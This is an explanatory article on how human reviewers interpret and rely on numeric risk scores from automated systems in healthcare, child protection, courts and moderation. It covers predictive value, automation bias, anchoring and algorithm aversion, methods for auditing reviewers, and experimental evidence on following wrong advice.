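# How human reviewers use numeric risk scores from automated safety systems

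## What a risk score says and what its reviewer has to decide

A risk score is a number that software produces to estimate or rank how likely a case is to involve a particular harm. Hospitals use risk scores to identify patients who may attempt suicide, child-protection agencies to sort reports of abuse, courts and police to judge who may reoffend, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. In most of these settings, a person, called the reviewer, sees the score and decides what happens to the case. This arrangement is meant to combine the software's capacity to process more records than any person could read with the reviewer's ability to notice things the records leave out. Whether it works depends on how the reviewer uses the score, which is easy to misread.

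### From a patient's record to a decision

Imagine a woman with a history of depression who has an appointment at a mental health clinic on Tuesday. On Monday night, software uses a statistical model to compute a risk score from her diagnoses, prescriptions and past emergency visits. The model was built from the records of earlier patients whose later history the health system knows. A case is flagged if its score reaches a chosen threshold. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health system leaders choose this threshold, such as the top 1, 5, 10 or 25 percent of scores, after weighing accuracy against staff capacity and the effectiveness of the treatment on offer. In this case the threshold is the top 5 percent and the woman's score falls within it, so a flag appears on the clinician's screen. The clinician asks her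 about suicidal thoughts and then decides whether to do nothing more, write a safety plan with her, refer her for therapy or, at the extreme, hold her in hospital against her will.

Before the clinician sees the flag, other people have decided which event the model predicts, over what period, and how high a score must be to trigger a flag. A reviewer needs to know all three to understand what the flag means.

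A reviewer may see the same calculation in several forms, of which a probability is the most informative. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes OxSATS, a calculator that estimates a person's probability of dying by suicide in the 12 months after a hospital visit for self-harm. Anyone with follow-up data can check whether such probabilities are accurate. If a model gives many women a 30 percent risk of cancer, about 30 in every 100 of them should turn out to have it, and a score that passes this test across its range is calibrated. A rank is less informative than a probability. Call screeners at the child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a number from 1 to 20, which puts families in order but doesn't give the probability of harm at any step. A colour band merges many ranks into one, and a flag has only two values.

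Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that grouping risk scores into bands loses information. Everyone in a band looks equally risky, while two people with almost the same score may get different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Wynants and colleagues still see a use for bands in emergency medicine, where there is no time to deliberate.

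How a score is used matters at least as much as its form. A score can determine which cases people review, as when a platform sends its moderators only posts that score above a threshold. Reviewers then never see harmful cases below the threshold, so they can't catch them, however skilled they are.

A score can instead inform a decision the reviewer would have to make anyway. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes its score as something staff use alongside their own experience when deciding whether to investigate a report. Such a reviewer can correct the software by investigating a report with a low score or by declining to investigate one with a high score.

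Or a score can set a default, a decision that takes effect unless the reviewer undoes it. Allegheny County's highest scores do this too, by marking a report for investigation. Staff can override the mark, which means making a different decision from the one the score implies. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the mark 61 percent of the time between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode it the rest of the time.

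### How much a flag tells the reviewer

Two figures describe how well a tool sorts cases at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Neither answers the question in front of the reviewer, who has a flagged case on the screen and wants to know how likely the harm is. That figure is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of flagged cases in which the harm is present or follows. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that involve the harm. Bayes' rule ties them together:

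PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts the true flags. The bottom line counts all the flags, true and false.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 500 will come to harm. The tool flags half of the 500 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, so its sensitivity is 50 percent and its specificity is 95 percent. The table compares this population with one in which the harm is ten times as common and the tool is the same.

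| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will come to harm | 500 | 5,000 |
| True flags | 250 | 2,500 |
| Harmful cases with no flag | 250 | 2,500 |
| False flags | 4,975 | 4,750 |
| PPV | 4.8% | 34.5% |

For the rarer harm, about 20 of every 21 flags are false. The tool wrongly flags only one in twenty people who will not come to harm, but there are 199 such people for every one who will, and the tool flags only half of those who will. For the more common harm, about a third of flags are correct.

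Multiplying the odds of harm by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate (50 ÷ 5 = 10), gives the same answer. Odds of 1 to 199 become 10 to 199, or a probability of 4.8 percent. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) found pooled ratios between 6.5 and 9.9 for published models, close to the 10 in this example. Better software could raise the PPV, but for half the flags to be true at the lower base rate, the tool would have to cut its false flags from 4,975 to 250 without losing any true ones. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) note that at a 1 percent base rate, a PPV of 50 percent requires a likelihood ratio of 99, and that researchers rarely see ratios that large.

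People who work with test results every day get this wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, with the base rate, sensitivity and specificity all supplied. Depending on the problem, between 57 and 93 percent of the physicians answered incorrectly, and they did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. The sample was small and came from two hospitals, but older studies of physicians found similar results. Two common mistakes are confusing the sensitivity with the PPV and forgetting the base rate. Counting people, as in the table, usually helps more than using percentages.

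Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold. Wynants and colleagues show this with a model for ovarian tumours. At a 6 percent threshold, it catches 98 percent of cancers and correctly clears 61 percent of benign tumours. At a 50 percent threshold, it catches 76 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of benign tumours. The figures can also change when a tool is used on a different population, so a reviewer should look for figures that match the threshold in use and the kind of case under review.

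### When a mostly wrong flag is still worth acting on

Twenty false flags for each true one sounds like a reason to switch the tool off. For some actions it is. Let C be the cost of acting on a person who did not need it, and B the benefit of acting on a person who did. Acting on every flag does more good than harm when the true flags times B outweigh the false flags times C, which comes to the same thing as

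PPV > C ÷ (C + B)

Wynants and colleagues use the same fraction to set the threshold on a calibrated score. In their cancer example, needless surgery does 5 points of harm through serious complications and a timely diagnosis brings 80 points of benefit, so surgeons should operate when the risk is at least 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6 percent. The calculation can also be reversed to find the trade-off that a threshold implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5 percent threshold implies a missed disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

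If the flag prompts a ten-minute conversation, then at a PPV of 4.8 percent the clinic spends about three and a half hours talking for each person at real risk it reaches. Many clinics would accept that if they had something useful to offer afterwards. If the flag instead led straight to removing a child from home, about 20 families would needlessly lose a child for each child protected, and very few people would defend that.

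Minor steps can also help reviewers decide whether to take more serious ones. The base rate among flagged people is 4.8 percent, up from 0.5 percent among everyone scored. If an interview were as accurate as the software, and its mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the people who still seemed worrying afterwards would have a risk of about 33 percent. This is the best argument for having a person follow up on the score, and it depends on the interview providing new information.

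*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation of two such actions. A programme of follow-up calls costing $96 a patient became cost-effective once the PPV for suicide attempts reached 0.8 percent. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy costing $1,088, the threshold was 1.7 percent. The required PPV depends on how well an action works as well as on what it costs. The therapy costs eleven times as much as the calls but needs only about twice the PPV, because it roughly halves the risk of an attempt, whereas the calls cut it by 17 percent.

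*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* rules out relying on these models for involuntary psychiatric holds, since PPV is low and the hold itself can do harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low PPV may not be a problem where a flag does the patient no harm. Spittal and colleagues oppose using such scores to allocate care at all, partly because more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide score below the usual cut-offs. Their objection is strongest where patients without a flag lose care they would otherwise have had, and much weaker where everyone gets a proper assessment and the flag only adds a phone call.

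The 4.8 percent is also an average. A person just over the threshold has a lower risk, and a person at the very top may have a far higher one, which is a reason to show the reviewer the score as well as the flag.

### Five ways to misuse the number

Researchers' terms for reviewers' mistakes overlap enough to cause confusion, so an invented case helps. A nurse is assessing a man whose risk score is 40 percent. A call to his family doctor would reveal that the overdose on his record belongs to another patient with the same name. Without that overdose, a careful clinician would put his risk at 5 percent.

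*Deference* means adopting the decision the score implies even when the reviewer's other evidence points against it. The nurse makes the call, learns of the mix-up, and refers the man as high-risk anyway because the screen shows 40.

*Automation bias* is over-reliance on automated output, and it often sets in before the reviewer has gathered any other evidence. For example, the nurse sees 40 percent and never picks up the phone. Following wrong advice in this way is an error of commission. The nurse would make an error of omission if the next patient, who has no flag, mentioned that he had been saving up tablets and the nurse let the remark pass because the software had raised no alarm.

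*Anchoring* means forming one's own estimate too close to a number seen beforehand. Here the nurse makes the call, strikes out the overdose, thinks it over honestly and settles on 25 percent. A reviewer can anchor on a score without trusting the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recounts 1974 work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Moving towards a good score is reasonable because it contains information, but moving further than that information warrants is a mistake.

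*Neglect* means deciding as if the score had not been shown. The nurse interviews the man, makes her usual calls and would have reached the same decision whether the score was 2 percent or 90 percent. Neglect does no harm here because the score was wrong.

*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection or discounting of automated advice that would have improved the decision. A week after the mix-up, the nurse is still thinking about it and dismisses a correct 40 percent score for a woman who has taken several overdoses but does not mention them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon and found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake.

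Deference and automation bias both appear in the records as a needless referral, but their remedies differ. A nurse who had the evidence and did not use it may need the authority to overrule the screen, while one who never looked may need more time per patient. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that a person with strong automation bias cannot also be averse to the software, but that curing the bias does not make anyone averse, so over-reliance and aversion are not opposite ends of a single scale.

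In the example, a reviewer who always agrees with the software turns its 5,225 flags into 5,225 referrals, 250 of them warranted. The software alone would have produced the same list sooner and at lower cost. A reviewer who never looks at the score makes the same decisions she would have made without the software. Those decisions may be good, but she neither uses the information in the score nor corrects its errors.

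A reviewer adds value when she can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as appropriate reliance. If she dismisses 60 percent of the flags at random, 100 true and 1,990 false ones remain, and the PPV stays at 4.8 percent. If she dismisses 60 percent of the false flags but only 10 percent of the true ones, 225 true and 1,990 false ones remain. The PPV more than doubles, to 10.2 percent, but 25 people who needed help do not get it. To do even that well, she needs something the model did not have, such as the call to the family doctor.

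## How to tell whether reviewers defer to a score, ignore it or anchor on it

The override rate is the easiest thing to count at a review stage, but it doesn't show which cases reviewers overrode. A low rate is therefore not reliable evidence that reviewers defer to the score, nor is a high rate reliable evidence that they ignore it.

### Why an override rate cannot settle it

Suppose a score and its threshold give a yes-or-no answer in each of 1,000 cases, and 950 of the answers are right. Three reviewers each override 50 answers. Amir overrides the 50 wrong ones, Beth overrides 50 right ones, and Carl picks his 50 at random.

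| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Beth | 0 | 50 | 90% |
| Carl (on average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 90.5% |
| Nobody overrides | 0 | 0 | 95% |

Carl's result follows from a formula that Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give for a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones:

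accuracy = (share followed × share right) + (share overridden × share wrong) = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

He does worse than someone who never touches the score, since 19 of every 20 answers he changes were right.

A very high override rate can show that a reviewer is less accurate than the software. The software makes only 50 mistakes, so a reviewer who overrides more than 100 answers must introduce more errors than she corrects. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general rule that a reviewer cannot be more accurate than the software if her override rate is more than twice its error rate. But this rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a reviewer may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous case.

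When harms are rare, reviewers can be right to override most flags. When the PPV is 4.8 percent, a perfect reviewer would dismiss about 95 percent of flags. The rate at which Allegheny County's staff followed the mark for investigation, 61 percent, also means little by itself. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Some judges' overrides improved on the algorithm and others' made matters worse, yet both groups overrode it at similar rates, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants.

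Agreement rates also don't separate people who relied on the software from people who already held the same view, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore define reliance only for cases where the person and the software initially disagree.

### Splitting the errors

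A better approach is to count mistakes separately for right and wrong scores:

wrong scores followed = number of wrong scores followed ÷ number of wrong scores

right scores rejected = number of right scores overridden ÷ number of right scores

Amir's figures are 0 and 0 percent, Beth's are 100 and 5.3 percent, and Carl's are 95 and 5 percent. Carl overrides wrong scores and right scores at the same 5 percent rate, as someone guessing would.

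An experiment shows why the split matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. People overrode 30.5 percent of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. People's accuracy was 61.8 percent with the plainest display, which gave only the AI's overall verdict, and 66.9 percent with the richest, which added separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The increase looks like better judgement.

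With the plain display, people overrode 44 percent of wrong advice and 32 percent of right advice, a gap of 12 points. With the rich display, they overrode 35 percent of wrong advice and 23 percent of right advice, a gap of 13 points. People agreed with the advice more often when they had the rich display, but they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. They would have scored 75 percent by agreeing every time.

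Guo and colleagues make the same distinction, dividing a reviewer's losses into those from following the software too often or too rarely overall and those from following it on the wrong cases. Amir, Beth and Carl all override the ideal number of answers, so the differences between their losses come entirely from the second part. Telling Carl to override less would bring him closer to 95 percent, but he would still be guessing which answers to override.

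A reviewer who follows a wrong score might have made the same error alone, so split error rates don't prove that the score caused the mistake. If reviewers record a decision before they see the score, an auditor can count how often they switch from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing a wrong score, and from a wrong decision to a right one after seeing a right score. Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and found a harmful reversal rate of about 7 percent. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds the two cases in which the reviewer keeps her first decision, rightly or wrongly, and cautions that nothing can be inferred about reliance when that decision already matched the advice.

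Most workplaces don't record what reviewers would have decided before seeing the software's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses a control group that never sees the advice. If 40 percent of the control group disagree with the software on a case, but only 10 percent of the people who saw its advice do, then the advice changed the decisions of about 30 of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, or 75 percent. Averaging these percentages separately for right and wrong advice gives an estimate of how much people rely on each.

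Asking reviewers how much they rely on the score is a poor way to find out. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen found that lay participants could not judge their own accuracy or the score's, and did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

### How far an estimate moves

Yes-or-no decisions hide small shifts. If reviewers give percentages, an auditor can calculate the *weight of advice*:

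weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (score − initial estimate)

A reviewer who first estimates the risk at 20 percent, sees a score of 60 percent and settles on 40 percent has given the score a weight of (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when the adviser was described as good.

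The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the score. A reviewer who goes from 58 to 63 percent after seeing a score of 60 has a weight of 2.5. If the reviewer starts at exactly 60, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers often clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the size of the effect. An auditor should report how many cases fell outside the range.

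Asking for a first estimate may also change what the reviewer does next, since people can cling to an answer once they have given it. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this by having only some participants commit to an estimate of re-arrest risk before they saw the score. Those who committed first ended up closer to the score, whereas anchoring on the score would predict that they ended up further from it. Participants also moved their percentage estimates substantially towards the score but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, similarly found that an irrelevant number shifted doctors' risk estimates but not their treatment choices. Because a number can change a reviewer's estimate without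 changing the decision, an auditor needs data on both.

The *anchoring index* does without a first estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman developed the method in 1995, and *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the formula in this form, apart from the absolute-value bars:

anchoring index = (median estimate of high group − median estimate of low group) ÷ (high number − low number)

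An anchoring test gives two groups of reviewers the same files but shows one group a score of 20 percent and the other a score of 60 percent. The anchoring index is the difference between the groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the scores. If the medians are 28 and 40 percent, the index is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their low and high numbers at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from people who had seen no number. Tests with risk scores should use closed files, because a false score on a live case could hurt someone.

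An index above zero clearly shows a mistake only if reviewers know the number is random. There is also no single correct weight of advice, although people often treat 0.5 as the ideal. *Context of advice* notes that equal weighting is correct only if the advice is exactly as reliable as the person's own estimate.

### How far it should move

The Bayesian benchmark is the estimate that a reviewer would reach by giving each piece of evidence its proper weight. The sum is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale:

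combined log-odds = base-rate log-odds + score's evidence + reviewer's evidence

Each source's evidence is the log-odds of its estimate minus the log-odds of the base rate. Without logarithms, combining the two sources means multiplying the score's odds by the reviewer's odds and dividing by the base rate's odds, which matches the formula in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024).

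The reviewer's starting estimate of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25, and the 60 percent score she saw corresponds to odds of 1.5. If the base rate is 10 percent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 0.111 = 3.375, or 77 percent. This is higher than either estimate because both put the person well above average, for separate reasons. If the base rate is 40 percent, her 20 percent is below average, and the benchmark falls to 36 percent. Her final estimate of 40 percent, midway between her starting estimate and the score, is far too low if the base rate is 10 percent and slightly too high if it is 40 percent.

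A weight on the score's evidence expresses the difference:

weight on evidence = (final log-odds − initial log-odds) ÷ (score log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

The weight reviewers put on the score is 0.38 at the lower base rate and 1.21 at the higher one. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains that a reviewer with a weight below 1 behaves as if the score were too extreme, and one with a weight above 1 behaves as if it were too cautious.

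These calculations assume that the estimates are calibrated and based on independent evidence. A reviewer who reads the same record as the software will often notice the same things, and combining the two estimates then counts that evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. If the score already reflects everything the reviewer knows, the right answer is the score itself, 60 percent. The benchmark for the same reviewer could therefore be 36, 60 or 77 percent. An auditor needs to know the base rate and how much the evidence overlaps to tell whether the reviewer anchored on the score or neglected it.

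Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much radiologists' evidence overlapped with an AI's, rather than assuming there was no overlap. They had radiologists read the same X-rays with and without AI predictions, mostly at least two weeks apart. They used the unaided readings to estimate how likely a disease was for each combination of human and AI evidence, then compared this with what radiologists concluded when they saw both. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its evidence as independent of their own. Treating the evidence as independent counts the shared part twice, which can make a reviewer perform worse with the score than without it, whereas giving the score too little weight only wastes information.

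The benchmark is harder to define when reviewers see only a flag. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, note that people who don't know how a system generates its messages have no single correct Bayesian answer. In their experiment, 377 people estimated whether a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their estimates. They revised most when the recommendation contradicted a view they held with near certainty, although the standard Bayesian model predicts relatively small changes in that case. Before faulting reviewers for misreading a flag, a manager should check whether anyone told them its sensitivity and specificity.

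### What field evidence can and cannot show

On a live service, researchers rarely control what reviewers see, so they look for comparisons that the service already provides.

The easiest method is to compare decisions before and after the score is introduced. If referrals jump in the month of the launch, the score may be the cause, but so may a new policy, a new manager or a change in the cases coming in. Fogliato and colleagues point out that courts reporting good results often introduced the score as part of wider reforms. Comparison with an office that didn't adopt the score helps, provided decisions in the two offices followed similar trends beforehand. Even then, this method measures only the score's total effect on decisions, not whether reviewers followed the scores that were right or the ones that were wrong.

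A clearer test is to compare cases just below and just above a threshold. They have almost the same risk but get different labels, so a sudden jump in decisions at the threshold is the effect of the label. Angelova and colleagues found that judges' release rates fell sharply where the recommendation switched from release to detain, and other researchers have used the same method to study flagged Wikipedia edits. The method doesn't measure the label's effect on cases far from the threshold. The absence of a jump also doesn't prove that reviewers ignore the score, because decisions would change smoothly if reviewers responded to the number itself. The method fails if staff can move a case across the threshold by changing the information they enter.

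Software sometimes shows wrong scores by accident, as happened in Allegheny County. Researchers can then recompute the correct scores and check whether reviewers' decisions followed those or the scores shown. This is strong evidence on deference because the reviewers were doing real work and didn't know about the fault. But researchers can't plan such accidents, and the resulting errors may be easier or harder to spot than the software's ordinary mistakes.

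Randomising which cases or reviewers get the score, as researchers have tried in child protection, rules out most other explanations for a difference in decisions. A difference too large to be due to chance can then be attributed to the score. If cases are randomised, however, reviewers may apply what they learn from the scores they see to cases without one, which makes the score look less influential than it is. A trial can also find no average effect because good and bad influences cancel out, so the analysis should separate cases where the score was right from those where it was wrong.

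In the last design, an auditor adds test cases with known answers to the queue. Only this design lets the auditor choose how many wrong scores reviewers see. The answers must be settled, the files must look ordinary, and someone must stop the decisions from taking effect. The nurse in the earlier example found the mistaken overdose by phoning the family doctor, but she can't do that for a test case unless the auditor has prepared the doctor's reply. Without such replies, the test measures how well reviewers read files but not what they can find out by asking other people.

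### Outcomes that nobody sees, and outcomes that the decision creates

An auditor must know the truth about a case to judge whether its score was right. For some harms, a panel can establish this by reviewing the case again. It can decide whether a post contains a threat, for example, even if a moderator removed the post. When the score predicts a future event, the reviewer's decision can change whether that event happens, so the outcome may not show whether the score was right.

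If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective outcomes, or selective labels, problem. Evaluating the software only on released defendants leaves out the people judges thought most dangerous. A judge can also lower the misconduct rate among released defendants just by detaining more people.

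Angelova and colleagues rely on defendants being assigned to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar people. In a simplified version with invented numbers, judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants see misconduct in 12, 14 and 16 percent of those released. Extending the line gives an estimate of 18 percent for a judge who released everyone. The 20 percent detained by the judge who released 80 percent would then have had a misconduct rate of about 34 percent if released, since 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 34 = 18. The researchers repeat this for defendants below each of many score cutoffs. They can then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a strict judge isn't mistaken for a skilled one. The method depends on extending the line correctly, and it needs many decision-makers who get similar cases, which a small clinic doesn't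 have.

Decisions also change outcomes. Suppose 100 flagged patients each have a 10 percent risk of attempting suicide, and the help they receive halves it. About five attempts follow instead of ten, and an auditor who compares scores with outcomes will conclude that the scores were too high. More effective help would make the scores look even less accurate. Decisions can also make a score look more accurate, as when a high score prompts an investigation that uncovers neglect that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

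The best protection is an outcome that the reviewer's decision doesn't affect. Doctors order later tests partly on the radiologist's recommendation, so Agarwal and colleagues instead used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the standard. Where only later events can show which decision was right, a service can decide borderline cases at random and follow up both groups, provided either decision would be ethically acceptable. Random assignment would be unacceptable when deciding whether to remove a child from her home.

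### Auditing a review stage

The numbers below suit a service with about 10,000 cases a quarter.

1. For every case, log the score exactly as the reviewer saw it, the threshold, the records she opened and when, her decision, her reason for any override and any later outcome. In a random tenth of cases, ask for her own estimate before the score appears, and for a final one afterwards.
2. Prepare 200 test cases from closed files with settled answers. In 100 the score should be right and in 100 wrong, with both false alarms and missed harms in the second set. A random draw would not do: if the score errs in 5 percent of cases, 200 files would contain only about ten errors.
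3. Send each test case to two reviewers, one with the score and one without, and mix the cases into ordinary work. Staff should know that tests occur but not which cases they are. The 400 readings add 4 percent to the workload.
4. Compare error rates with and without the score, separately for the right and the wrong scores.

A hundred readings give a usable but rough figure. If reviewers follow 30 of the 100 wrong scores shown to them, the 95 percent margin of error is

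1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.09

so the true rate probably lies between 21 and 39 percent. With 20 readings the margin would be 20 points, and cutting it to 4.5 points would take 400. If reviewers who didn't see the score made the same mistake in 15 of 100 readings, the score added 15 points, give or take about 11. Even a perfect result, with no wrong scores followed in 100, is compatible with a true rate of 3 percent. These margins treat the readings as independent. They are too narrow if a few reviewers make most of the mistakes, so it helps to spread the cases widely. With 20 reviewers, each meets only about five wrong scores, far too few to grade anyone individually.

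| What reviewers do | Errors when a wrong score is shown, compared with no score | Errors when a right score is shown, compared with no score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell right scores from wrong ones | About the same | Fewer |
| Defer, or show automation bias | More | Fewer |
| Neglect the score | About the same | About the same |
| Reject it out of aversion | The same or fewer | The same or more |
| Anchor on it | Estimates drift too far towards the score, and decisions may not change | Estimates move towards the score, sometimes further than they should |

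The auditor needs the log to tell some rows apart. If reviewers who followed wrong scores never opened the record that contradicted them, the problem is probably automation bias. If they opened it and followed the score anyway, they may be deferring. A rise in overrides after a well-known mistake suggests aversion. To check for anchoring, the auditor needs the estimates from the random tenth and the Bayesian benchmark, calculated with a base rate from the service's own records.

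## How often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice in experiments

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide which advice will be wrong, so they can count how often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. The results vary widely, and the experiments differed so much in their tasks, participants and advice that a percentage means little unless the reader knows how the experiment was done.

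### Wrong prompts and missing prompts in a cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated monitoring aid. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Each of the 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half the students also had the aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct. Across 100 events, the aid gave 88 right prompts and six wrong ones, and missed six events.

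Students with the aid overlooked 41 percent of the events it missed (errors of omission), while students without it overlooked 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong prompts (errors of commission), although instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted those prompts. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong prompts.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where its prompts were right, about two fewer where it gave no prompt, and about four fewer where its prompts were wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once about 20 percent of its prompts were wrong or missing, if students kept responding to it the same way. So a reviewer can have a serious automation bias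 and still do better with the software than without it.

Telling people that a system is fallible does not seem to be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. The students followed wrong prompts even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its prompts were right when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

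Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Some worked in pairs, some were told they must verify every prompt, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error, and the result for pairs suggests that adding a second reviewer may not catch the first one's mistakes. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

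Professional pilots made the same mistakes in a simulator test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, yet virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A log of the records a reviewer opened is therefore better evidence of what she checked than her own account.

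### Wrong suggestions in medicine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
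|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 percent of the time across the 40 images, but would have been right 70 percent of the time if they had copied every suggestion. They were also more likely than more experienced radiologists to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more false alarms.

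These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that misgraded three images in ten, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led them to trust the tool. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misgraded without one.

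Doctors who consult a language model face a similar problem with written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

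Doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for doctors whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 29 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice, not with no advice, it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than working alone.

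Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. The clinicians accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5 percent of the right ones, even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct. The second figure is slightly uncertain because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. On average, the clinicians said they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, so some may have had doubts and accepted the advice anyway.

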